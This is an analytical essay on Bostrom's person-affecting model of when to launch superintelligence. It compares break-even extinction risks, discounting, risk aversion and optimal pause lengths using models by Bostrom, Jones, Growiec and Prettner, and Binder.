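Suppose developers could launch superintelligence now with a P(doom) of 20%, or in 50 years with a P(doom) of 5%. Suppose also, as in Bostrom's simplest model, that people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch and can expect to live 1,400 years after a successful one. Launching now gives the average living person 1,120 years. If developers wait, only 29% of people now alive will survive until the launch, and the average falls to about 410 years. On a person-affecting view, launching now is much better.

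Now suppose that possible future people count equally. Waiting shortens the lives of people alive today by 710 years on average, but it raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if survival would add more than about 4,700 years of future people's lives (710 ÷ 0.15) for each person alive today. A population of today's size would reach that total in about 4,700 years, and our species has already existed for about 300,000.

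Waiting is often still better even if future people count for much less than living ones. If humanity would last another million years at its present size, waiting would be better even if a future person counted for 0.5% as much as a living one. To prefer the early launch in this example, someone would have to give future people almost no weight or think that humanity has a short future anyway.

### Astronomical Waste

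In his 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though the argument seems to favor speed. Existential risk includes extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. If humanity could use the galaxies for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time, and a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction would lose as much on average. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that reducing existential risk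 by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The paper also considers the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the distant future, each living person would lose about 40 years to extinction. Bostrom thought this would be a terrible disaster, but one comparable to poverty and disease. He then argued that we should assign at least a 1% probability to breakthroughs that would let some living people survive long enough to enjoy that future. Those people would have far more to lose, both from extinction and from dying of old age before the breakthroughs came. On this view, one must balance speed against safety, while a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety.

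Haggstrom finds the 2026 paper's focus on living people "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom, given how much his earlier work emphasized the far future. But the 2026 paper quantifies a trade-off that Bostrom described in 2003. He also wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the person-affecting perspective favors speed. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that people with this view should fear extinction again once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life. That makes sense if the chance comes from ordinary medicine or narrower AI, because people alive at the time would then have centuries of life to lose and little need for AGI.

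Bostrom left the impersonal perspective out of the 2026 paper to keep it from getting even longer, and he warns in the forum version that the work of covering it "might never get done". He wrote that the person-affecting view might be a caucus in a "moral parliament". He had developed this idea with the philosopher Toby Ord for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

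The parliament is meant to prevent one theory from winning just because it puts more at stake. If we multiplied the number of lives at stake under each theory by the theory's probability, 10²³ possible people would outweigh 8 billion living ones even if the impersonal view had only a 1% chance of being right. In the parliament, a view with a 1% chance gets 1% of the seats. Delegates for the two views might agree to spend heavily on safety and to wait for a few years, but not for centuries. Bostrom's models therefore describe what one party would want before bargaining, and the compromise would usually involve a longer delay than the models recommend.

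### How advocates of faster AI use the premise

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument sounds person-affecting because the victims are people who exist, but he also wants the world's population to grow to 50 billion or more and to settle other planets, so he is not neutral about making happy people. He can ignore the conflict between the two views because he dismisses the danger, and both views would favor speed if P(doom) were zero.

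In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) takes the danger more seriously. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one. Both answers make sense if we count only the deaths of people alive today. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If AGI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points.

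Barnett gives two reasons for leaving out the far future. The first is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do in the next 20 or 30. But Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that extinction is one of the few cases in which we can predict the distant future, because a country whose people have all died will not recover.

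The second reason is that AIs that killed humanity would presumably build a civilization of their own, whereas an asteroid might destroy all complex life. Barnett calls extinction by AI "a catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but it would not prevent 10²³ future lives if AIs can have lives that matter morally, as he thinks they can.

This weakens the impersonal argument for caution, but the AIs' civilization would have to be almost as good as ours to defeat it. In the example above, if the AIs' future were worth half as much as a human one, waiting would be better as long as humanity could last more than about 9,500 years. If it were worth 99% as much, the threshold would be about 470,000 years, which is still tiny compared with the billions Bostrom had in mind. Barnett thinks an AI civilization could just as easily turn out better than ours. But if AIs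 had killed 8 billion people, that would be some evidence that their values were bad.

In the LessWrong discussion, Barnett also rejected the impersonal view on moral grounds. He said giving significant weight to so many possible people turns everyone alive into "a rounding error", and called this a ghastly moral stance. He acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. In his essay, he also says that delay would do little to reduce the risk. Someone who accepted his moral views but thought a year of safety work would remove two percentage points of risk should support a delay.

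Andreessen's talk of murder raises the separate question of whether people who slow AI harm those who die waiting. Barnett thinks they do, and compares a law that pauses AI to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. Another participant replied that failing to provide a cure is different from causing a disease. Barnett's comparison also leaves out the danger to others. If the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be justified even though the patient would die.

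### The dispute under Bostrom's paper

Habryka wrote that using the person-affecting view to guide policy is like asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing other people to avoid it. This comparison is unfair to people who hold the view for unselfish reasons. Another participant pointed out that creating new happy people is not obviously the altruistic thing to do while existing people suffer.

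Habryka's more serious objection, like Jan Kulveit's, was that living people care about what happens to humanity after their own deaths. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. A person-affecting view can count these wishes, because if living people want humanity to survive, extinction is bad for them in one more way.

How much this changes depends on how strong the wishes are. In Bostrom's model, the advantages and disadvantages of the first year of waiting can nearly cancel out, and then even a mild wish for humanity to survive would justify that year. But to justify the 50-year wait in the example above, the average person would have to value humanity's survival as much as 4,700 years of their own life.

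Barnett doubts that most people have such strong wishes. He points out that people save little for the distant future, have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The birth rate is poor evidence, since someone can want humanity to continue without wanting another child. Habryka points to climate policies that look decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries. He also thinks almost any politician would be horrified if everyone in the world became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

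Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such long-term problems than on their present citizens, and may even take more from future generations than they give, because they borrow so heavily. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" described what governments do better than neutral concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about the living, but said this is very different from not minding extinction. Habryka is right, and the spending Bostrom describes is compatible with a good deal of concern for humanity's survival.

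Barnett also cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues. The researchers asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said which step was worse, the first (from no catastrophe to 80% dead) or the second (from 80% to 100%). Someone who cares mostly about future generations should choose the second, because only extinction prevents recovery. Fewer than a quarter of the participants in the main American sample chose it, and Barnett quoted the researchers' conclusion that people asked in this direct way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad".

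Other versions of the question gave different results. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, nearly half chose the second step. When the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, better than today in every way, about three-quarters chose it. Most people apparently think first of the immediate deaths, but many also care about the lost future once someone describes it. Since Bostrom's success case includes such a future, the study supports Barnett less than the quotation suggests.

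Habryka also argued that, on this view, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify a launch that otherwise kills everyone. Suppose alchemists in the year 1300 had made an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. By the same reasoning, people should have taken it, and then almost certainly none of us would exist. A strict person-affecting view would not count our nonexistence as a reason against taking it.

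No earlier generation had such an elixir, so the example tests the principle rather than showing how it has worked in practice. Humanity in 1300 would probably have died in the first attempt, so it would not have helped if people needed to take this kind of gamble only once because survivors, with centuries of life to protect, would then be careful. The example is a strong reason not to decide the matter by one generation's interests alone.

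The participants also disagreed about whether Bostrom should have written the paper this way. Bostrom said he was exploring only one perspective, which Haggstrom called a "deniability clause". Haggstrom held him responsible for publishing this analysis first when the other might never appear. Habryka complained that the paper states conclusions, such as the claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without repeating the moral assumption behind them. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept, and that his earlier papers on existential risk had done the same for the impersonal view. That is a fair defense of the method, but readers who see only the surgery analogy could easily miss the assumption.

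### A case for caution that counts only the living

A person-affecting view can also support efforts to reduce extinction risk. In a 2018 essay, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, the British doctor and researcher Gregory Lewis roughly estimated that such efforts would cost thousands of dollars per year of life saved. He counted only the benefits to people already alive. Health services in rich countries often pay more than that for treatments, though the best charities in poor countries can save years of life for less.

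Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar argument about governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They proposed that the United States fund measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI, and thought a package costing less than $400 billion could lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of about 340 million, that would save up to 340,000 lives on average. US agencies commonly value a life saved at around $10 million, so the benefit could exceed $3 trillion without counting foreigners or future generations.

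Lewis, Shulman and Thornley argue for spending money on safety, which is much easier to justify to the living than delaying a technology that might save them. About 3 million Americans die each year, or 0.9% of the population. If AGI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points to save as many Americans as would die because of it. That is nine times the reduction Shulman and Thornley expected from their whole package.

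The hope of much longer lives also makes safety work more valuable. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk would give the average living person less than five extra months if people would live no longer after AGI than they do now, but 14 years if they would live 1,400 years. Anyone who wants AGI soon because it might add centuries to people's lives should therefore value making it safer about 35 times as much as they would if lifespans stayed the same.

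## The highest risk worth taking

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares only two choices, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Waiting for a safer version will often be better than either, but the simple case shows most clearly what the argument depends on.

### Forty years against 1,400

Let x be P(doom). On Bostrom's assumptions, launching AGI now gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 without AGI. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as x is below the break-even risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

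Bostrom also gives a general form that allows for changes in the quality of life. As before, a yearly risk of death m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so a life whose years each have quality q is worth q/m. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before AGI (2.5%) and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (0.07%). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before AGI and q₁ afterwards. If life after AGI were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise only from 97% to 99%, because it is already close to 100%. Quality matters much more if AGI adds fewer years.

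| Years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk, same quality of life | Break-even risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 115 | 65% | 83% |
| 210 | 81% | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The first row is Bostrom's modest case, in which AGI adds only 20 years. The second corresponds to Amodei's lifespan of 150, and the third to the earlier example of a 10% chance that medicine stops aging. Even 33% is well above the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that survey asked about a broader kind of catastrophe. So a launch could raise life expectancy even if it added far fewer than 1,400 years.

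Bostrom presents these figures as thresholds for life expectancy, but a gamble can raise the average even if it will probably leave everyone worse off. Launching with a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately still raises the average from 40 years to 56. The captions of his tables nevertheless call the figures "acceptable" risk, which the arithmetic alone cannot establish. The formula does not address the moral question of whether anyone may impose such a risk on other people.

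He also suggests that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could plausibly be as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If a misaligned AI would spare humanity one time in ten, P(doom) would be 90% even if misalignment were certain, and 90% is below the threshold. But the argument holds only if the survivors also get 1,400 years. If they got only their usual 40 years, launching would give people an average of four years.

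### Why richer people value years of life over money

Bostrom measures the benefits of AGI mainly in years of life. Economists usually start with consumption, the goods and services that people use, and find that it matters a great deal whether AGI provides consumption or years of life.

Hall and Jones (2007) tried to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. A family that already has two cars gains less from a third, as with televisions and clothes. But an extra year of life gives people more time to enjoy everything they have, so it makes sense for them to spend a larger share of their income on living longer as they get richer. Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share of US spending on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of the century.

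Relative risk aversion measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar. If it is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if it is 3, to an eighth. It also measures caution, because people who would gain little from being twice as rich have little reason to gamble with what they have.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) uses this idea to calculate how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. (The figures here are from the working paper; a journal published the final version in 2024.) Jones starts from the value Americans place on their lives, about $250,000 per year of life, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units. If risk aversion is 2, doubling consumption raises that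 value to 6.5 and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If risk aversion is 1, multiplying consumption by ten raises the value to 8.3, and the value has no upper limit.

### How much risk Jones's planner accepts

Jones imagines a social planner who adds up everyone's welfare, including people born later, and gives somewhat less weight to the future. AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but it might kill everyone as soon as the planner adopts it. The planner should adopt it if the risk is below 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI), which is Bostrom's rule with welfare in place of life-years. Jones also considers a singularity in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and a version of each case in which AI cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%.

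| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Infinite consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, so if the economy would otherwise stand still, the planner would accept up to a one-in-seven chance of losing everything, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

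Lower mortality has a much larger effect because it adds years of life, so the ceiling on the value of each year doesn't limit it. Halving the risk of death doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If the planner cared equally about all those years, this would justify a risk of 50%. But Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and the chance of dying reduces the value of later years further. A stream of future years is then worth 50 of today's years at the old death rate (1 ÷ 0.02) and about 67 at the new one (1 ÷ 0.015). Fifty is three-quarters of 67, so lower mortality alone justifies a risk of 25%, regardless of how much people value extra money. Faster growth adds the last few percentage points.

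Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units". In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's income per person in the United States. But if the benefit is longer life rather than money, about five more months would make up for the same risk for someone with 40 years left.

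Small changes in the risk can also reverse the planner's decision. In a simpler model by Jones, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the planner never turns the AI on, because a 10% rise in consumption justifies that risk only while a year of life is worth less than five times yearly consumption, and a year of life is already worth six times yearly consumption. At a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

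A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI only makes people richer. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner values all the extra people. In another example, he fixes the number of births and lets people live twice as long, and the acceptable risk is 50%. These high figures depend on the choice being now or never. Otherwise, a planner who cared about future generations could wait until AI was safer and still give nearly all of them longer lives.

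### A much lower estimate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would accept almost no risk of human extinction from AI. Their main example uses a 3% discount rate and assumes that the economy grows by 1.75% a year under human control and by 30% a year if an AI that shares our goals takes over. The planner would accept a risk of up to 45% that the AI instead kills everyone at once if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001% at 2. They conclude that society should probably avoid such an AI unless it is almost completely safe.

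The figures are low partly because their planner gains only consumption. If we add Bostrom's assumption that a successful launch cuts the yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 0.07%, the acceptable risk for a planner who counts only people now alive rises from 0.28% to about 44%, at a risk aversion of 1.5. Nearly all of that comes from the extra years of life.

Growiec and Prettner consider whether AI might save lives. They reply that a misaligned AI is far more likely to cause human extinction than asteroids, supervolcanoes and the other dangers it might protect us from. But Jones is concerned with ordinary deaths, such as those from cancer and heart disease, which kill many millions of people every year. Their reply works only for someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the same number of ordinary deaths.

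The other reason is how far people start above the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Both papers have to set this level, and the further people are above it, the less they gain from getting richer. In Jones's model, Americans today consume seven times that level if risk aversion is 2, and 16 times if it is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner's results are consistent with people starting at about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption. Jones's figure is six times, based on the values that policymakers use.

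This assumption greatly affects the result. If we put Jones's value of life into Growiec and Prettner's main example, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16% when risk aversion is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when it is 2. Growiec and Prettner vary growth, discounting and risk aversion widely, but not this starting level. Their finding that caution rises steeply with risk aversion is sound, but their figures of well under 1% are not good evidence of how much risk people should accept for faster growth.

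They also warn against taking the exact numbers too seriously. Their formula uses one number for both people's caution about extinction and their willingness to put off consumption, though the two may have little to do with each other. They add that the decision may fall to a few politicians or heads of AI companies who seem unusually willing to take existential risks. A risk aversion of 1 or less might describe such people better, and the highest risk worth taking under the model would then be much higher.

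Even a planner who accepts large risks has good reason to reduce them. At a risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if there were no other way to get the growth. Yet the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it seems because, when consumption grows by 30% a year, it is roughly equivalent to a seven-year delay.

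### Whether extinction is worse than everyone's death

Bostrom's formula treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that one person in ten will die, since each person's chance of death is 10% in both cases. Jones's formula does too, but he acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of everyone dying much worse. If they are right, he says, the acceptable risks could be lower.

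*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why people might reasonably feel this way. A completely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying individually and dying in human extinction. If the yearly chance of each is 1%, that person discounts the future by about 2% a year. Someone who cares about their whole family line also counts the births that replace deaths. If births and deaths balance, that person discounts the future only for the 1% chance of extinction, because no descendants would survive it.

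For people who think this way, curing aging is worth less and extinction is a greater loss than Bostrom assumes, so their break-even risk is below 97%. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version in which people value a child about half as much as themselves, because the child carries half of their genes. Having children then makes up for only part of the loss from their own death.

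The paradox in the title is that people who recognize a danger of extinction may do less to prevent it. If there is a 2% chance of extinction each year, there is only a 36% chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit that arrives in 50 years. This makes long-term projects less attractive, including research that might eventually make extinction less likely. The effect is real, but when the danger is larger, safety work can also reduce it by more. Someone who expects extinction soon might give up on slow research and still pay a great deal for measures that would work within a year.

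### When extra years lose value

Hall and Jones's claim that years of life keep their value is plausible for someone who might live to 90 instead of 80, but much less certain for someone who might live another 1,400 years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

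He allows for this with a second kind of risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra years of life, rather than extra consumption, lose value. A life of L years has a value of L to the power of 1 − γ. Bostrom takes a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for γ from studies in health economics and uses 0.26 as the middle value. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, but at 0.26 it is only about 14 times as valuable (35 to the power of 0.74). Launching is then worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about one in 14, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%.

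Diminishing value therefore makes little difference by itself unless it is much stronger than these studies suggest. A discount rate matters much more. At 3% a year, the 40 years people have now are worth about 18 of today's years, and the 1,400 years are worth only about 33.

| Risk aversion over years of life | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% |
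| 0.15 | 95% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 35% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% |

The numbers Jones uses for consumption would not work here, because at 1 or above this formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, and no chance of a longer life could justify any risk. People accept risky operations to live longer, so the right number for most of them is presumably below 1.

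The coin flip gives a rough way to judge which row is most realistic. Someone with 40 years left and a risk aversion of 0.26 would accept a 50% chance of immediate death in return for a 50% chance of living about 102 more years. At 0.8, they would want the same chance of 1,280 years. Many people would probably refuse the first offer, which suggests that 0.26 is too low for gambles this large. Health economists mostly study lifespans of decades, and nobody knows whether their estimates hold for lives of many centuries.

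How far medicine can extend life still matters more than the exact value of γ. If AGI would give people 60 years instead of 40, a risk aversion of γ = 0.26 lowers the break-even risk from 33% to 26%. Adding a 3% discount rate lowers it to about 11%, barely above the 10% chance that Evan Hubinger gives of AI killing all humans within ten years.

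## The best time to launch

Even if launching AGI immediately would be better than never launching it, a later launch may be better still if researchers can make AGI safer in the meantime, although people will go on dying during the delay. Similarly, a heart patient might be right to prefer a risky operation to none, but do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon.

In Jones's model, the danger from a dangerous AI accumulates until someone turns it off, so he asks how long to leave it running. Bostrom treats the danger as a single event at launch and asks when to launch. He admits that developers may release superintelligence gradually, with no single moment of launch, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply.

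### Humanity's survival

Bostrom cites a very simple model of the launch date that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder's planner cares only whether humanity survives. Each year brings some chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a superintelligence that shared our goals would end those dangers. Waiting makes AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers for longer. The planner should wait as long as the proportional yearly increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If another year would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of 1.1%, waiting is worthwhile only if the other risks total less than about 1.1% a year.

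If safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, the planner should launch once

P(doom) ≤ b / (b + r)

Here b is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and r is the yearly rate at which P(doom) falls. If b is 0.1% and r is 10%, the planner should wait until P(doom) is about 1%. If b is 1%, with the same r, the planner should launch when P(doom) is about 9%.

Binder pointed out that a selfish decision-maker would use a larger b. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch once P(doom) fell to 9%, even if humanity as a whole should wait for 1%. A new safety technique that cut P(doom) from 12% to 8% might prompt that government to launch at once, so Binder warned that spreading such techniques could sometimes increase the danger. But the government would eventually have launched at 9% anyway, so the technique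 does harm only if, without it, someone would have stopped the government or made AI much safer first.

### A person's own survival

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to individual deaths, replacing the risk of extinction from other causes with the 2.5% yearly chance that a person now alive dies.

Suppose P(doom) is 50% today and the safety progress rate is 10%, meaning that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Launching now gives people an average of 700 years (half of 1,400). If developers wait a year, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying first, which lowers the average by about 17 years. But P(doom) falls from 50% to 45%, which raises the average by 70 years, so waiting is clearly better. As P(doom) falls, each further year removes less risk, and people lose more if they die before the launch.

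The best moment to launch is when the gain from a little more waiting equals the loss:

r × P / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − P) / m₁

P is the current P(doom), and m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly risks of death before AGI and after a successful launch (2.5% and 0.07%). On the left are the years gained from greater safety, plus the year that people live through while they wait. On the right are the years lost because some people die first. Solving for P gives Bostrom's rule, which is to launch once

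P(doom) ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The continuous rate r is −ln(1 − g), where g is the yearly safety progress rate, so a g of 10% gives an r of 10.54%. The threshold is then (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1054), or 18.6%.

The time to reach the threshold is ln(starting risk ÷ threshold) ÷ r. With a starting risk of 50%, this is 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch, but average life expectancy would still rise from 700 years to about 910. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and with 5%, developers should launch at once.

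The table combines the thresholds with some of the waiting times that Bostrom gives.

| Safety progress rate | Launch once P(doom) falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
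| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes little safer. With no progress at all, the risk threshold for launching immediately is the break-even risk of 97%. If progress is very fast, most of the risk reduction happens within a year or two. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is 9.6 years, at a progress rate of about 8%.

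The eight-month figure looks more precise than it is, because from a starting risk of 20%, waiting eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of about 1,120. A reader on LessWrong reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The wait grew from eight months to 11 years, which would cut P(doom) at launch from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's main table grew by at least four years. (The same reader found that the table misprints the wait for a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress as 14 years instead of 31.) Someone who cares mostly about living people but somewhat about humanity's future should therefore want to launch much later than the model's best date.

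### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. The table shows their effect when the safety progress rate is 10%.

| Model | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life after AGI twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
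| And risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years of life lengthens the best wait before launch, because most of the extra years are centuries away, while a failed launch kills people now. The effect is largest when safety work is slow. If safety progress is 1% a year and the starting risk is 50%, a 3% discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

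If life after AGI would be better as well as longer, every year of delay is also a year of worse life, so the best wait is shorter. But at a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching while P(doom) is above 34%, because it is worth waiting for a better chance of reaching that life. Without discounting, the limit is 19%, and Binder's formula gives the same figure if b is 2.5%.

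A higher discount rate can move the best launch date later or earlier, depending on how much AGI improves the quality of life. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after AGI is no better than life now. If life after AGI is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. Impatient people care less about living for centuries, but they also dislike putting off a better life that could begin soon.

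Risk aversion lengthens the wait again, because people who value their first extra century more than their tenth have less reason to gamble for all of them. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is between 7.7 and 9.0 years across Bostrom's range of 0.15 to 0.35 for risk aversion. A different formula for risk aversion gives a similar wait of 7.4 years. Together, the three refinements shorten the original wait of 9.4 years by only one year, mainly because they partly offset one another.

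### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, developers could launch AGI today and safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a fuller model with two phases, the first before AGI exists and the second when it exists but developers deliberately delay releasing it widely.

During the first phase, before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and theory. In the second phase, once AGI exists, they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

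| Part of the pause | Length | Safety progress rate | P(doom) at the end, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

In this scenario, developers should launch at once if the starting risk is 1%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

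These results largely follow from the assumptions. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end when the first, second and third parts end, respectively. Bostrom tries eight scenarios, each with seven starting risks. Some pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases, and in 32 of those it ends exactly when progress is due to slow down. The pauses are short mainly because he assumes that the rapid progress will be short. If the second part lasted five years instead of one, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be nearly five years, and P(doom) at launch would be about 9% instead of 26%.

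In this model, a careful pause can still end in an unsafe launch, with a P(doom) of 26%. The developers end the pause when further safety work is too slow to justify the deaths and delay.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could shorten the first phase. Suppose AGI is ten years away, safety work proceeds at 5% a year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to launch in 11.3 years, with a P(doom) of about 16%. If people could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to skip all ten years, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a P(doom) of 26%. Living people would accept an extra ten percentage points of risk to get AGI ten years sooner. But if AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 95%, it is better to use the full five years and then pause for another five rather than accelerate.

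Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly, then slow down before releasing it at full scale. He thinks the pause will be easier to influence than the date AGI arrives, which depends on technical difficulty and on investment in a competitive industry. He also expects a small change in the length of the pause to matter more than an equal change in the arrival date.

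But the advice to hurry depends on being able to pause afterward. In the example with AGI ten years away, people who skipped those years and then could not pause would launch at 50%, not 26%. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. Until there is a credible way to pause, the argument for being swift is much weaker than the slogan suggests, even without counting the harm a badly designed pause could do.

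### A policy instead of a date

Developers may learn how dangerous a system is while they work on it, but they can't use that knowledge if the launch date is fixed. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows P(doom) when AGI first exists. It is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Developers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its P(doom) at the time, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

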